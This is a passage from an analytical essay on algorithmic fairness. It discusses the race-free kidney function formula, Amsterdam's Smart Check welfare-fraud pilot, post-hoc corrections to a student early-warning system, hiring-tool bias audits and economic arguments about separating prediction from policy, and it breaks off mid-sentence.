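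The network first planned to make the reviews voluntary, because it expected hospitals with long lists to complain about the work. Most people who commented on this wanted the reviews to be compulsory, so that a patient's chance of getting time back would not depend on which hospital had listed them. Programmes also had to notify all their candidates, and they had to attest by 3 January 2024 that they had finished (OPTN, 2024).

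WHYY's *A biased test kept thousands of Black people from getting a kidney* describes one of the people affected, Jazmin Evans, a student in Philadelphia. She had been waiting four years for a kidney when her hospital wrote to tell her that she should have joined the list in 2015 instead of 2019.

By June 2025, 21,119 kidney transplant candidates had received credit for extra waiting time, totalling 51,061 years. The median gain was 1.7 years and the largest was more than 21, according to HCPLive's *How Rewriting Race-Based GFR Equations Changed Kidney Transplant Access*, which summarises a national study led by the physician Rohan Khazanchi.

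### What happened to transplants

Khazanchi's team compared trends in transplant rates before and after the waiting-time rule took effect, using records of 181,314 candidates. Among Black candidates, the rule was associated with an immediate rise of 5.3 transplants per 1,000 listings. The rate then fell slowly, but it fell at the same pace among other candidates, so the decline was probably not caused by the rule's effect fading. The Arizona Daily Star reports that 7,484 of the people who received credit got a kidney during the study, though some of them would have had a transplant without the rule.

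Donated kidneys are scarce, so a candidate who moves up the list moves ahead of someone else. The study found no significant change in the transplant rate for other groups, though that does not prove that nobody waited longer. Growth in supply probably softened the effect. *2 Year Race-Neutral eGFR Calculations Monitoring Report* (Li, 2024) compared the two years before the July 2022 ban with the two years after it. Total transplants rose by 11 percent. White patients' share fell from 42.6 to 40.0 percent, but the number who received a kidney rose from 20,998 to 21,843.

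Over the same period, the share of transplants that went to Black patients rose from 28.4 to 30.2 percent. The share of Black candidates who joined the list before starting dialysis rose from 25.4 to 28.6 percent. Li warns that the waiting-time rule was in force for most of the second period, so these figures cannot separate its effect from that of the new formula. They also cannot rule out other causes. For example, deaths on the list fell in every group, not only among Black candidates.

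The choice of formula still matters after race is removed. The network allows any race-neutral formula, and some formulas use a second blood marker, cystatin C, along with creatinine. Research described in UCSF's *For Black patients, nixing ‘race adjustment’ may improve kidney transplant odds* suggests that the creatinine-only formula may narrow the racial gap in waiting time before dialysis more than the formula with both markers, though the finding needs confirmation in other groups of patients.

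### The patients without old test results

Obayemi and colleagues followed 274 Black candidates whom Northwestern Medicine in Chicago had to review. Fewer than one in three got time back. Of the rest, some had lost no time, but others could not prove their loss.

| Outcome at Northwestern | Candidates |
|---|---|
| Received extra waiting time | 109 |
| No qualifying test result on file | 104 |
| Already off the list | 26 |
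| Already had a transplant | 26 |
| Had died | 9 |

Among the 213 who were still alive and waiting, nearly half had no usable result. Patients' old test results may be scattered among emergency departments, family doctors and private laboratories, and some clinics have reportedly erased those that used the race multiplier. Other hospitals have reported success rates of 26 and 54 percent. Some searched harder by contacting patients' earlier doctors or asking patients to check their own records.

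The need for proof may also have favoured patients who already had better care. *A Race-Inclusive Policy Kept Many Black Patients Off the Kidney Transplant Waiting* (Glasgow, 2026) reports research by Jesse Schold, a professor of transplant surgery. Schold found that 32 percent of Black candidates' listings were modified, a share that varied between centres, and thinks that people with better access to care could probably also get their earlier results more easily. Someone who first learned of their kidney disease in an emergency room might have nothing to submit, even if the old formula would have delayed them just as long.

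The waiting-time rule illustrates the third premise. It is a social remedy, but it relies on data whose quality depends on the unequal care that made the rule necessary. The network had considered giving every approved candidate the same amount of time, but rejected the idea because individual losses varied so widely. A flat credit that required no old test could have reached the 104 patients at Northwestern. It would also have given time to some people who had lost none, disadvantaging others in the queue, and given too little to those who had lost a decade. Paying staff to help patients find their records would avoid that trade-off where the records still exist.

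Another decision about data makes the shortfall hard to measure. The network's committees considered requiring each programme to submit a list of the Black candidates it had found eligible and ineligible. They settled for a signed attestation because collecting new data would have required another public consultation and delayed the start. The earlier start probably helped waiting patients, but without the lists the network was less able to tell which hospitals had missed people.

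The rule covers only candidates on the list, so it did not help Black patients whom no doctor had referred for a transplant, or those who died before the review. Black Americans are more than three times as likely as white Americans to develop kidney failure, yet make up only about 30 percent of the list. Mass General Brigham's *National Policy to Remedy Harms of Race-Based Kidney Function Estimation* calls for further help for patients who face other barriers to early kidney care and transplant evaluation.

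### One known error and one body able to act

A sceptic could reply that both cases were unusually easy to remedy. The kidney formula contained a single published number that anyone could remove. One network had authority over every transplant programme in the country, and it could restore the waiting time that patients had lost. In the other case, the researchers had the tool's inputs, label and outcomes, which companies seldom share, and the manufacturer cooperated.

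Few of these advantages exist elsewhere. COMPAS's formula is private, and its label depends on policing. No agency can give a defendant back six weeks spent in jail. Pymetrics served 156 employers, each of which makes its own hiring decisions. These health cases are therefore weak evidence of how often a similar repair would succeed.

The committees that wrote the kidney waiting-time rule disagreed about patients who had qualified through dialysis. Some members wanted to exclude them, arguing that they might have joined the list late because a doctor referred them late, which happens to people of every race. Others replied that the old formula could have caused the late referral. As a compromise, the rule required a test result to cross the threshold. This tied the credit more closely to the formula, but it could not establish what a doctor would have done with a lower number years earlier.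 Causes were hard to separate even with a known multiplier and dated blood tests, and they will usually be harder to separate in a court or a bank.

The network changed the formula first and dealt with the past afterwards, which could suggest that it did not need joint design. That order was reasonable, since holding back the new formula until both rules were ready would have delayed more patients. The committees had also asked for views on restoring lost time while they were still consulting on the formula. But the rule restoring lost time took effect more than five months after the formula rule, and hospitals then had a year to carry it out. An agency that expects to correct a formula can save time by working out early whom the old one has harmed, and by telling laboratories and clinics to keep the records needed to prove it.

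A social remedy depends on technical choices whenever a service is limited and someone uses data to choose who gets it. If everyone gets the service, as when a county sends court reminders to all defendants, there is no selection for a bad label to distort.

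## Confusions that arise when the two remedies are separated

Many organisations leave technical remedies to engineers and social remedies to managers or officials, so each side has to rely on the other's account of its work. For example, an engineer might report that a model is "fair", and a manager might then tell the public that the decisions are fair, although nobody has examined them. Such misunderstandings can lead an organisation to choose the wrong remedy or stop looking for one too early. Five are common enough to describe separately.

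### Four meanings of "bias"

People call a tool "biased" when its data are skewed, when it makes more errors for one group, when its use breaks discrimination law, or when it accurately reflects unjust conditions. A tool can have any of these problems without the others, and each needs a different remedy.

The hospital tool, for example, predicted medical costs accurately for both races, so a manufacturer that checked only for faulty data and unequal errors could have called it unbiased. Cleaning the data would not have helped the sicker Black patients who missed out on a place.

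The word "fairness" causes similar confusion. *This Thing Called Fairness* (Mulligan, Kroll and colleagues, 2019) compares how different disciplines use it. The paper describes engineers' focus on results, social scientists' focus on institutions, and a legal sense in which a fair procedure lets people see and challenge the evidence against them. Suppose a company accepts 80 percent of men on their qualifications and 80 percent of women by drawing lots. The selection rates are equal, but the company has applied an arbitrary rule to women only. Mulligan and colleagues think the argument over COMPAS was so bitter partly because people did not make clear how they were assessing fairness.

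Mulligan and colleagues offer a set of questions for comparing ideas of fairness, and suggest asking what a speaker is contrasting fairness with. They do not propose a single definition, because people within the same field also disagree. In 2003, for example, a majority of the US Supreme Court held that a law school could consider race in admissions, while Justice Thomas argued that the constitutional guarantee of equal protection forbade it. In 2023, the court ruled against such admissions policies.

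The legal meaning of "bias" also needs to be broken down by cause. *Eboigbe on Code, Data, and Design in Algorithmic Discrimination* (Legal Theory Blog, 2026) summarises a paper by Edwin Eboigbe that matches three causes of a discriminatory result to three legal theories.

| Cause | Legal theory |
|---|---|
| Someone wrote a discriminatory rule into the code | Disparate treatment: treating people differently because of a protected characteristic such as race |
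| The model learned a pattern from skewed data | Disparate impact: a neutral practice that harms one group disproportionately without sufficient justification |
| Someone chose the inputs or the label without testing whether they would discriminate | A duty to investigate, which courts have barely developed |

Eboigbe warns that a good defence against one claim can be useless or even harmful against another. For example, a company accused of disparate impact might show that it set a separate threshold for each race, but that would be evidence of disparate treatment. The hospital tool fits best in the last row because its fault was an untested choice of label. If that is right, one of the best-documented cases of algorithmic bias falls under the least developed legal theory, although a patient might also try to claim disparate impact.

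### "Fair" before anyone has used it

Another confusion is assuming that a model labeled "fair" will produce fair results in use. Selbst and colleagues explain this with an idea from Trevor Pinch and Wiebe Bijker, who studied how arguments over new technologies end. Sometimes influential people declare the problem solved, which Pinch and Bijker call rhetorical closure. They may also redefine the problem to fit a solution they already have. Selbst and colleagues worry that designers will do this with fairness, by agreeing that it can be defined mathematically and then assuming that any system with a fairness formula is fair. People judged using the system usually have little say in whether the problem is considered solved.

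Amsterdam's city government did more than most organisations to avoid this mistake. It built a tool for screening welfare applications, corrected it until it passed a fairness test, and then tried it on real applicants alongside caseworkers.

### Amsterdam's Smart Check

The fullest account is the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), a joint investigation by Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the newspaper Trouw. The city gave the journalists several versions of the model and data on how the model had scored real applicants.

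When someone in Amsterdam applies for welfare, a caseworker checks the application and can pass it to investigators. Investigators may demand bank records, summon the applicant or visit their home unannounced, and the investigation may delay payments. More than half of these investigations find nothing wrong. In 2019, the city began designing a tool called Smart Check to choose which applications to investigate. The city hoped to investigate fewer people and find more errors, and projected that the tool would keep up to 125 residents out of debt collection and save €2.4 million a year.

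Officials had reason to be careful, because a national algorithm for detecting childcare benefit fraud had contributed to a scandal. The Dutch state wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents, most of them migrants or the children of migrants, and the government resigned over the scandal in 2021.

Smart Check used an "explainable boosting machine", a type of model that lets staff see how each input affects a score. Its 15 inputs included the applicant's assets, earlier benefits and number of recorded addresses. The city left out gender, nationality and age, and avoided stand-ins for ethnicity such as postal codes. It trained the model on 3,400 past investigations. Sennay Ghebreab, a University of Amsterdam researcher whom the city consulted, pointed out that if caseworkers had made more mistakes with one ethnic group in those investigations, the model could learn to associate that group with more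 fraud.

According to *Researchworthiness*, the tool's public entry in the city's Algorithm Register, one employee would check whether a flagged application deserved investigation, another would investigate, and a third, not the tool, would decide the application.

#### The first test and the correction

The city measured fairness by whether applicants from different groups were wrongly flagged at similar rates. The first model failed this test in May 2022. It was nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag applicants with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one, and 14 percent more likely to wrongly flag men than women. The city also ran the test on its caseworkers, which few organisations do, and found that they were instead more likely to wrongly flag Dutch nationals and women.

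The team then reweighted the training data so that non-Western applicants whose applications had contained meaningful errors counted for less, and Western applicants with such errors counted for more. Suppose, for illustration, that the records show errors by 500 of 1,000 non-Western applicants and 400 of 1,000 Western ones. If each non-Western error counts as 0.9 and each Western error as 1.125, the model learns from the equivalent of 450 errors in each group.

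After the reweighting, the model wrongly flagged Dutch and non-Dutch applicants equally often. It also appeared 20 percent more accurate than caseworkers in internal tests. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, told the journalists, "Because it was fair … we could continue the process."

#### The objections

The city's data protection officer, its Personal Data Commission and the consultancy Deloitte all approved the project, but the Participation Council, a 15-member advisory body that includes welfare recipients and their advocates, opposed it. After presenting the plan in autumn 2021, the city responded to the Council's comments by using fewer inputs and dropping age. In March 2022 the Council still wrote that the experiment affected citizens' fundamental rights and should stop. It argued that the algorithm was disproportionate because only about 3 percent of applications were fraudulent.

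The arithmetic partly supports this objection. At a 3 percent fraud rate, 48 of 1,600 applications are fraudulent. A tool that flagged a tenth of all applications, including all 48 fraudulent ones, would still flag 112 people who had not committed fraud. But investigators also look for honest mistakes that could leave someone in debt later.

De Koning doubted that the whole Council would ever have supported the tool, because its members feared another scandal. They also had other priorities. Anke van der Vliet, a longtime member, and other advocates wanted the city to deal with rising living costs, the constant paperwork and officials' distrust of recipients.

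Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, objected to the correction itself. Equal error rates for Dutch and non-Dutch people can hide unequal rates within each group. If the model wrongly flags 10 percent of Dutch men and women, but 5 percent of non-Dutch men and 15 percent of non-Dutch women, the two groups can have the same average. Correcting the gap between non-Dutch men and women could leave another, such as one between migrant women in different neighbourhoods.

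#### The live pilot

In the pilot, which ran from April to July 2023, the model scored nearly 1,600 real applications, and a caseworker also reviewed each one. The model flagged more people than the existing process, although the city had built it to flag fewer, and it was no better than caseworkers at finding applications that needed investigation. It was also biased again, this time in the opposite direction.

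| Who did the flagging | Nationality wrongly flagged more often | Sex wrongly flagged more often |
|---|---|---|
| Caseworkers, before the pilot | Dutch | Women |
| First model, May 2022 | Non-Dutch | Men |
| Reweighted model, live pilot | Dutch | Women |

The journalists found that the model was also more likely to wrongly flag applicants with children, a bias the city had not tested for. De Koning and others wanted about one more year to improve the model. In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the official in charge of social affairs, ended the project, and later explained that it would have been very difficult to justify a pilot that showed so much bias. The city estimated it had spent €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte.

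The Algorithm Register entry, last changed in September 2025, lists Smart Check as out of use. But it still states that the model treats groups more equally than the existing process and chooses applications better than staff do, and it gives no pilot results. Someone who read only the entry might think the city had withdrawn a fair and effective tool.

#### What one pilot can show

The pilot gave the city good reason not to adopt this version of Smart Check, but it cannot show that every such tool would fail, or why this one did. Applicants in the pilot may have differed from the people in the old investigations, or the reweighting may have overcorrected.

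Some of the reversal could also be chance. The published account does not give the pilot's error rates, but a hypothetical example shows how uncertain they might be. Suppose 750 applications from Dutch applicants and 750 from others had no errors, and the model wrongly flagged 8 percent of the Dutch applications and 6 percent of the others. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about one time in eight.

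The pilot also does not show that caseworkers are fairer than the model. Caseworkers and the live model were both more likely to wrongly flag the same groups. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who worked on the project, said that cancelling it meant going back to a process with its own biases. The city promised a report on those biases but has postponed it several times.

### Correcting a model that the buyer cannot open

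Amsterdam could retrain its model, but organisations that buy a tool often see only its scores, so their technical remedy is to adjust those scores afterwards. *Fairness Theatre* (McConvey, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) tested six such corrections on an early warning system, a tool that predicts which college students are unlikely to finish so that advisers can offer them help.

The researchers could not experiment on a vendor's model, so they built a substitute from 168,550 records of first-semester students at a public college in Ontario. No correction could rely on inspecting or retraining this substitute. The label recorded whether a student completed the programme in the time allowed. Students who withdrew, failed or transferred all counted as unsuccessful.

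Before any correction, the system flagged 24 percent of domestic students and 8 percent of international students. It missed 44 percent of the domestic students who did not succeed and 56 percent of the international ones. The table shows how many of 42,138 test predictions each correction changed when the researchers applied it to gender and then to residency.

| Correction | How it works | Changed for gender | Changed for residency |
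|---|---|---|---|
| GetFair | Looks for one threshold that balances fairness and accuracy | 942 | 942 |
| Decoupled classifiers | Recalculates the scores separately for each group | 0 | 0 |
| Reject option | Changes borderline predictions according to group | 1,688 | 1,141 |
| Bias scores | Reverses the predictions with the highest estimated bias | 4,842 | 76 |
| Bias mitigation | Changes predictions that seem to depend on the student's group | 0 | 706 |
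| Group-balanced thresholds | Aims to predict success for half of each group | 14,329 | 15,485 |

The bias-score method shows how a metric can improve while the service gets worse. The method targeted a small gap between men and women in how often the system wrongly flagged successful students. That gap fell from 3.5 percentage points to 0.3, mainly because the method removed so many students from the list. The share of unsuccessful students the system missed rose from 56 to 84 percent among women and from 41 to 73 percent among men. The gap between men and women here also narrowed, so a dashboard that displayed only gaps would have shown progress on both measures. McConvey and colleagues use the term "fairness theatre" for cases where the metrics on an institution's dashboard converge while the errors that affect students stay the same or get worse.

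Bias mitigation failed for another reason. The researchers' version of the method treats the smallest group as disadvantaged and predicts success for more of its members. International students were the smaller group, so all 706 changes took international students off the advisers' list, and the share of unsuccessful international students whom the system missed rose from 56 to 77 percent.

A favourable prediction gets a loan applicant a loan, but a struggling student who is predicted to succeed gets no call from an adviser. McConvey and colleagues describe international students as already advantaged because the model predicted success for more of them, but the struggling students among them were already more likely to be overlooked. The designers of a correction cannot tell which group needs help unless they consider what happens after a student is flagged.

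The researchers reran the test, defining the disadvantaged group as the one with the lower rate of predicted success. Bias mitigation changed nothing. The reject option narrowed the residency gap in that rate from 16.1 to 8.6 points, but the share of unsuccessful domestic students it missed rose from 44 to 50 percent.

Group-balanced thresholds came closest to equal selection rates, but flagged about half of all students. At a college with 3,000 new students and 15 advisers, each adviser would have about 100 students to contact in the first weeks of term. McConvey and colleagues conclude that this would make the system useless for deciding whom to help first. That is probably right with the present number of advisers, but the same thresholds cut the share of unsuccessful students whom the system missed to 16 percent for domestic students and 9 percent for international students. A college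 that could afford more advisers or offer a cheaper kind of help might find them useful.

The study covers one college, and its exact figures may not apply to any real vendor's model. The researchers wrote the code for all six methods themselves, so another version might not treat a small group as a disadvantaged one. They also worked from old records and did not observe how advisers or students would respond. The limits on the buyer are more likely to apply elsewhere, since a college that sees only scores cannot change the label or the data behind them.

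### Trade-offs between metrics and conflicts between values

The choice between equal selection rates and a useful list results partly from how many advisers the college employs, though it looks like a conflict between fairness and good advice. *Disciplining deliberation* (Fazelpour, 2024) argues that people often misread trade-offs in this way. It examines the trade-offs between accuracy and fairness and between accuracy and interpretability, which is how well people can understand a model.

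The mathematics behind both is simple. Let *H* be all the models an engineer could choose, *F* the ones that satisfy a fairness rule, and *L*(*h*) the error of model *h* on a set of data. Because *F* is part of *H*,

lowest *L*(*h*) in *F* ≥ lowest *L*(*h*) in *H*.

The rule therefore cannot reduce the lowest possible error on those data, and it may increase that error. It may also leave the error unchanged, because many models are often about equally accurate and one of them may already satisfy the rule.

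Even when the fairness rule reduces accuracy, it does not necessarily make decisions worse, because the model may be accurately predicting the wrong thing. At the hospital, predicting cost accurately conflicted with treating equally sick people equally, and a better label removed much of the conflict.

The model may also be only one part of the decision. Fazelpour gives an example in which a human expert works with one of two models on two equally common types of case. Lower numbers mean less error. In the last two rows, each type of case goes to the expert or the model, whichever has the lower error on it.

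| | Type 1 | Type 2 | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Model B | 0.45 | 0.65 | 0.55 |
| Expert | 0.75 | 0.45 | 0.60 |
| Model A with expert | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.475 |
| Model B with expert | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.45 |

Model A is more accurate on its own, but Model B is more useful to the expert because it does well on the cases the expert handles poorly. Choosing Model B would lead to more accurate decisions, provided that the team could tell which cases the model handles better and which the expert does.

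Effects can also change over time. An update that makes a model more accurate overall may introduce errors in cases where staff had learned to trust it, so the decisions they make with it get worse. Fazelpour also cites research in which a move towards equal representation lowered performance in very uniform teams but raised it in teams that were already fairly diverse. An initial drop in performance may therefore be temporary.

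Smart Check supports part of this argument. The reweighted model seemed both fairer and more accurate than caseworkers in internal tests, but it was neither in the live pilot. Officials deciding how much accuracy to give up for fairness would have relied on figures that did not match the model's performance in use.

Fazelpour accepts that some conflicts are real. For example, giving more people a say can improve a decision but also delay it. The conflict between having equal error rates and having predictions that mean the same thing for every group is harder to avoid than the ones Fazelpour discusses, because a better partner or label doesn't remove it while true base rates differ and prediction is imperfect.

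### A bias audit and a test of whether the tool works

A bias audit of hiring software does not show whether the software's scores predict anything useful, and even random scores could pass. Yet Narayanan reports that vendors use these audits as a selling point, and knows of no vendor that has let independent researchers test whether its scores predict job performance. Some hiring tools judge applicants by how long they wait before popping a virtual balloon, which has no obvious connection to most jobs.

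US discrimination law may add to the confusion. An employer has to justify a test only after someone has shown a disparity, so it may never have to justify a worthless test that treats all groups alike.

New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, has a similar gap. Before using certain automated hiring tools, an employer must have had an independent auditor compare results by sex and by race or ethnicity within the past year, and must publish a summary. The law does not require evidence that the tool identifies good workers. Few employers seem to publish even the audit. *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024) reports that students searched the websites of 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 of the notices that applicants should receive. This does not prove that the others broke the law, because the law applies only to tools that replace or substantially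 assist human judgement, and employers decide for themselves whether theirs do.

A tool that predicts badly might still be no worse than what it replaces. Narayanan thinks traditional interviews are not very effective either, so an employer may lose little by automating them and save a good deal of money. Those savings would be a reason to use the tool, but they would not show that it predicts well.

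Amsterdam tested for both bias and usefulness, and needed live applications to test either reliably. After the reweighting, an auditor checking for differences by nationality would have found nothing wrong. The apparent 20 percent gain in accuracy disappeared in the pilot, so testing usefulness on old records can also mislead.

### Problems that each side assigns to the other

A problem can go unaddressed when engineers consider it a policy matter and officials consider it a technical one, because nobody takes responsibility for it. Narayanan discusses how Amazon chose neighbourhoods for free same-day delivery in 2016. Amazon said it had considered only efficiency and cost, but an investigation found that white residents were more than twice as likely as Black residents to live in an area that qualified. Engineers could respond that segregated housing is the government's responsibility, while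 officials could respond that delivery areas are Amazon's.

No metric can determine how much of the country's past injustice a company should make up for. Narayanan believes the public should settle such questions through democratic debate, and that experts who present their answers as technical are bringing in their own values unnoticed. Some in the field respond that marginalised communities have waited long enough and that changing public opinion takes too long. Narayanan considers acting without public support a strategic mistake, because people will resist a fairness rule they never accepted.

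Smart Check shows how responsibility can be split within one government. Equalising wrongful investigations was a political choice, but elected council members heard about the project only in March 2023, years after work had begun. One member, Elisabeth IJmker, felt that the city was informing the council rather than asking it, and thought the council still had to debate what counts as bias and when profiling is justified. The city told the journalists that national law creates distrust and obliges municipalities to punish people. The data scientists could change the weights and city officials could stop the tool, but neither could change the penalties that made people so afraid of being wrongly flagged.

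Buying a tool splits responsibility further. In the arrangement McConvey and colleagues describe, the vendor chooses the label without knowing how many students the advisers can meet, and the college has to answer for the results even though it doesn't know how the vendor produced them. Students never see their scores, so they cannot challenge them.

Fazelpour finds the same division among researchers and governments. Philosophers and policymakers decide which value should come first, and engineers are then supposed to pick the matching model. When the US government sought "AI talent" for responsible use of AI, it meant people with technical and data skills. But choosing a label, or which model to pair with a human expert, already affects which values the system serves, and people who understand only one side of the work are likely to miss this effect.

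Separating the two remedies can also leave a tool's purpose unexamined. De Zwart asked why Amsterdam did not build an algorithm to find people who were entitled to welfare but had not applied. IJmker recalled a colleague's suggestion that the city could have spent the money on staff to contact residents in person. A team assigned to make fraud detection fair had little reason to consider either idea.

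## Arguments for separating the tasks or refusing the tool

Someone can accept all three premises about how technical and social remedies affect each other and still reject joint design. They might think that different people should choose the two kinds of remedy, that a county should fix a bad score without waiting for a joint plan, or that the planners have no authority to make one. Some opponents of pretrial detention would rather have no tool than a better one.

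### Why some economists would leave the predictor alone

The most precise argument for dividing the work comes from Rambachan, Kleinberg and colleagues (2020), in *An Economic Approach to Regulating Algorithms*. They imagine an official with a limited number of places to fill who cares about equality between groups. The official must first decide how to predict each applicant's outcome, then how to turn the predictions into admissions. Rambachan and colleagues prove that the official's concern for equality should affect only the second decision. Kleinberg, Ludwig, Mullainathan and Rambachan had reached a similar result in 2018 for an official who also cares directly about how many members of the disadvantaged group get in.

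The main step of the proof is short. Let θ be the predicted outcome if a person gets a place, such as a worker's expected output. Let ψ be the weight that the official gives to outcomes in that person's group. The official wants the highest possible total of ψ × θ, so the places should go to the people with the highest values. If the last person to get in has a value of λ, the rule is

admit if θ > λ/ψ.

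Suppose λ is 0.6, and the official gives the advantaged group a weight of 1 and the disadvantaged group a weight of 1.25. The thresholds are then 0.6 and 0.48, respectively, and the predictions stay the same.

Hiding information from a predictive model can hurt the people it is meant to protect. Suppose 100 men and 100 women with gaps in their work history apply for a job. Most of the men's gaps followed a dismissal, while most of the women's followed parental leave. If hired, 40 of the men and 70 of the women would do the job well. The employer accepts anyone with at least a 60 percent chance of doing well. A model that uses each applicant's sex recommends all the women, but without that information it gives everyone a 55 percent chance and recommends nobody.

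Rambachan and colleagues argue that biased records do not change the result. An employer whose performance reviews are prejudiced should still use them if they contain any information about productivity, and then correct for the prejudice. Similarly, a hospital that knew the usual spending per chronic condition for each race could keep using the tool to predict cost, divide each prediction by the figure for the patient's race, and rank patients by illness.

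Past discrimination can make a model more favourable to the group that suffered it. *An Economic Perspective on Algorithmic Fairness* (Rambachan, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2020) describes judges who release Black defendants only at a lower level of risk than white defendants. The Black defendants they release then miss court less often than the white defendants they release. Since courts can only observe whether released defendants return, a model trained on their records will rate Black defendants as safer. The direction of the effect depends on how the records arise. If police patrol Black neighbourhoods more heavily, a model trained on arrest records will tend to rate Black defendants as riskier.

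### What the separation result leaves joined

The theorem separates the predictor from everything else, including the threshold. The threshold is also a technical remedy in the terms used here, so this is not a division between engineers and officials. Engineers can build the predictor without knowing the budget, but setting the threshold requires it, because λ depends on the number of places, which is usually a budget decision. If the programme grows until λ is 0.4, the thresholds in the example fall to 0.4 and 0.32.

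Even this narrower separation assumes agreement on what θ should measure. Rambachan and colleagues acknowledge this and give the hospital tool as a case where the assumption may fail, because health care providers care about cost and society cares about health. Correcting for biased records is also difficult, because the hospital could not divide by the right figures until researchers with clinical records had discovered that spending differed by race. Dividing by an average also does not help a Black patient who lives too far from a clinic to see a doctor and so has no recorded costs.

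The official must also be free to set a different threshold for each group, which US law often forbids. A lender who has to use one threshold and cannot see race can act on a concern for equality only by changing the predictor, perhaps by dropping a feature on which members of a disadvantaged group do badly.

Legal scholars disagree about how far the prohibition reaches. Kim (2022), in *Race-Aware Algorithms*, disputes the assumption some make that a designer who considers race to prevent bias against Black people is discriminating against white people and needs a special justification. Xiang (2021) points out that US law generally treats discrimination as a decision made "because of" a protected characteristic, and suggests causal methods that use race to cancel its influence on the data. Both wrote before the Supreme Court's 2023 ruling on university admissions, so an agency that relied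 on either would take a legal risk.

The same economists divide the work another way in *An Economic Perspective on Algorithmic Fairness*. They split the gap between two groups' predictions into differences in base rates, in how badly the records measure the outcome, and in the model's own errors. Suppose a tool predicts that 45 percent of one group and 25 percent of another will miss court, and that 10 points of the gap come from base rates, 7 from the records and 3 from the model. Better data and labels could remove the 10 points that come from the records and the model, but the other 10 would need upstream reform. This would be a sensible way to assign responsibility, but somebody first has to estimate the parts, which takes knowledge of both the records and the lives of the people in them.

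A shared budget can also link the technical and social tasks. Narayanan cites work by Juan Carlos Perdomo showing that, under certain conditions, an agency does more good by serving more people than by predicting better who needs help. Suppose an agency can afford either 1,200 training places or a model and 1,000 places. Without the model, half the places go to the people who need them most, so the agency reaches 600 of them. The model is worth buying only if it raises that share above 60 percent. An engineering team with its own budget would have no reason to compare the model with the extra places.

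### Taxes instead of fairness rules

A second argument for separating the tasks is that decision rules should be left alone and disadvantaged people helped through taxes and benefits. It comes from an older debate about whether judges should bend legal rules to favour the poor. In *Why the Legal System Is Less Efficient than the Income Tax*, Kaplow and Shavell (1994) argue that the income tax can always achieve the same redistribution at a lower cost.

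In their example, high earners pay 30 percent of their income in tax, and an inefficient legal rule transfers another 1 percent to the poor. High earners keep 69 cents of each extra dollar, as they would under a 31 percent tax. The rule therefore discourages work as much as the tax would, and it also distorts whatever activity it regulates. If courts charge rich people more than the harm they cause in accidents and poor people less, the rich will take too many precautions and the poor too few.

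Kaplow and Shavell give a numerical example of this waste. Accidents and precautions cost each person $1,000 under an efficient rule and an average of $1,250 under the redistributive rule. A legislature could replace the redistributive rule with the efficient one and adjust taxes so that everyone is as well off as before, with $250 per person left over to share out.

The same argument applies to lending. Suppose a fairness rule costs a lender $10 million by forcing it to make bad loans, and the borrowers gain $7 million. Taxing the lender $8 million and giving the money to the borrowers would leave both better off than the rule does. A fairness rule can even harm the people it is supposed to help, as in the lending simulation by Liu and colleagues.

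But the borrowers get the $8 million only if the legislature passes the tax. If the chance of that is below seven in eight, they can expect more from the inefficient rule. Kaplow and Shavell consider the objection that legislatures redistribute too little, but their response gives the borrowers no reason to expect the money. They doubt that courts could redistribute much without legislators noticing, and they leave aside what courts should do in a democracy.

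Kaplow and Shavell's argument also covers only the overall distribution of income, and they expressly set aside payments that people deserve. A wrongly jailed defendant has a claim to liberty that a tax credit does not satisfy. An income tax treats Black and white households with the same income alike, so it cannot remove a racial gap between them.

Some fairness remedies do not reduce efficiency. A hospital that switched its label from total cost to avoidable cost would admit more Black patients and probably save more money. Kaplow and Shavell's case for taxes applies where a rule gives up something of value, which replacing a badly chosen label often does not do.

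They add that people who write tax policy need to know who gains and loses from legal rules. A government that accepted the division of labour would therefore still need engineers to report how their tools affect different groups.

### Fixing the tool before fixing society

Upstream reform can take decades, while a company can replace a label in months. People who stress urgency also argue that algorithms are easier to correct than people. Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues, writing with the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, observe that it can be very hard to find out whether a person has discriminated, since people may lie about their reasons or not know them. A regulator with access to a hiring model can submit the same application twice, changing only the applicant's sex, and compare the scores.

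Rambachan and colleagues base a proposal for regulation on this advantage. When humans decide, letting firms consider more facts about applicants makes their predictions more accurate, but it also gives prejudiced firms more ways to screen people out. If firms use algorithms and disclose their data, training procedure and decision rule, a regulator can see which facts predict performance. It can then require prejudiced firms to use the same rule as other firms, which reduces discrimination to zero in the model.

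That result assumes that applicants with the same characteristics perform equally well in both groups, that firms and society want the same outcome, and that the regulator's only aim is to prevent discrimination. It also depends on much more openness than Northpointe offered or New York City's hiring law requires.

The possible gains in criminal justice are large. Narayanan quotes a 2018 study in which Jon Kleinberg and colleagues compared judges' bail decisions with an algorithm's. In their simulations, the algorithm cut crime by up to 24.7 percent with the same number of people in jail, or cut jailing by up to 41.9 percent with no more crime, and also reduced racial disparities. Suppose judges jail 300 of 1,000 defendants, and 100 of those they release commit crimes. At best, the algorithm could reduce the crimes to about 75 or the number in jail to about 174.

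These are estimates of what would happen if courts followed the algorithm. Where judges were free to ignore the recommendations, as in Virginia, risk assessment left overall incarceration about the same. Judges' overrides likely account for some of the lost gains. Victoria Angelova, Dobbie and Yang found that most judges who overrode a bail algorithm made worse decisions than the algorithm would have. Forbidding overrides might recover some of the benefit, but in Virginia it would also have lengthened sentences for young people. A court can install a better predictor quickly, but it still has to decide how judges should use it.

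Urgency is still a good reason not to delay a remedy that helps on its own, as the new kidney formula did. Joint design requires people to consider how the remedies interact, and they can often do that while the first one is in use.

### What a month of liberty is worth

The two results of the bail simulation come from the same predictions. The threshold a court picks depends on whether it prefers less crime or fewer people in jail. The study shows that a court with either preference could do better than it does now, but it does not show which preference is right.

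In *Pretrial Detention and the Value of Liberty*, Stevenson and Mayson (2022) try to answer that question. Economists often convert such harms into money, but a dollar means different things to rich and poor people, so they had people compare the harms directly. In The Appeal's *Virtually No One Is Dangerous Enough to Justify Jail*, their example is a choice between a month in jail and being the victim of a robbery.

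Such answers imply a threshold. If a detained person would otherwise have committed a crime with probability *p*, detention is worth its cost only when

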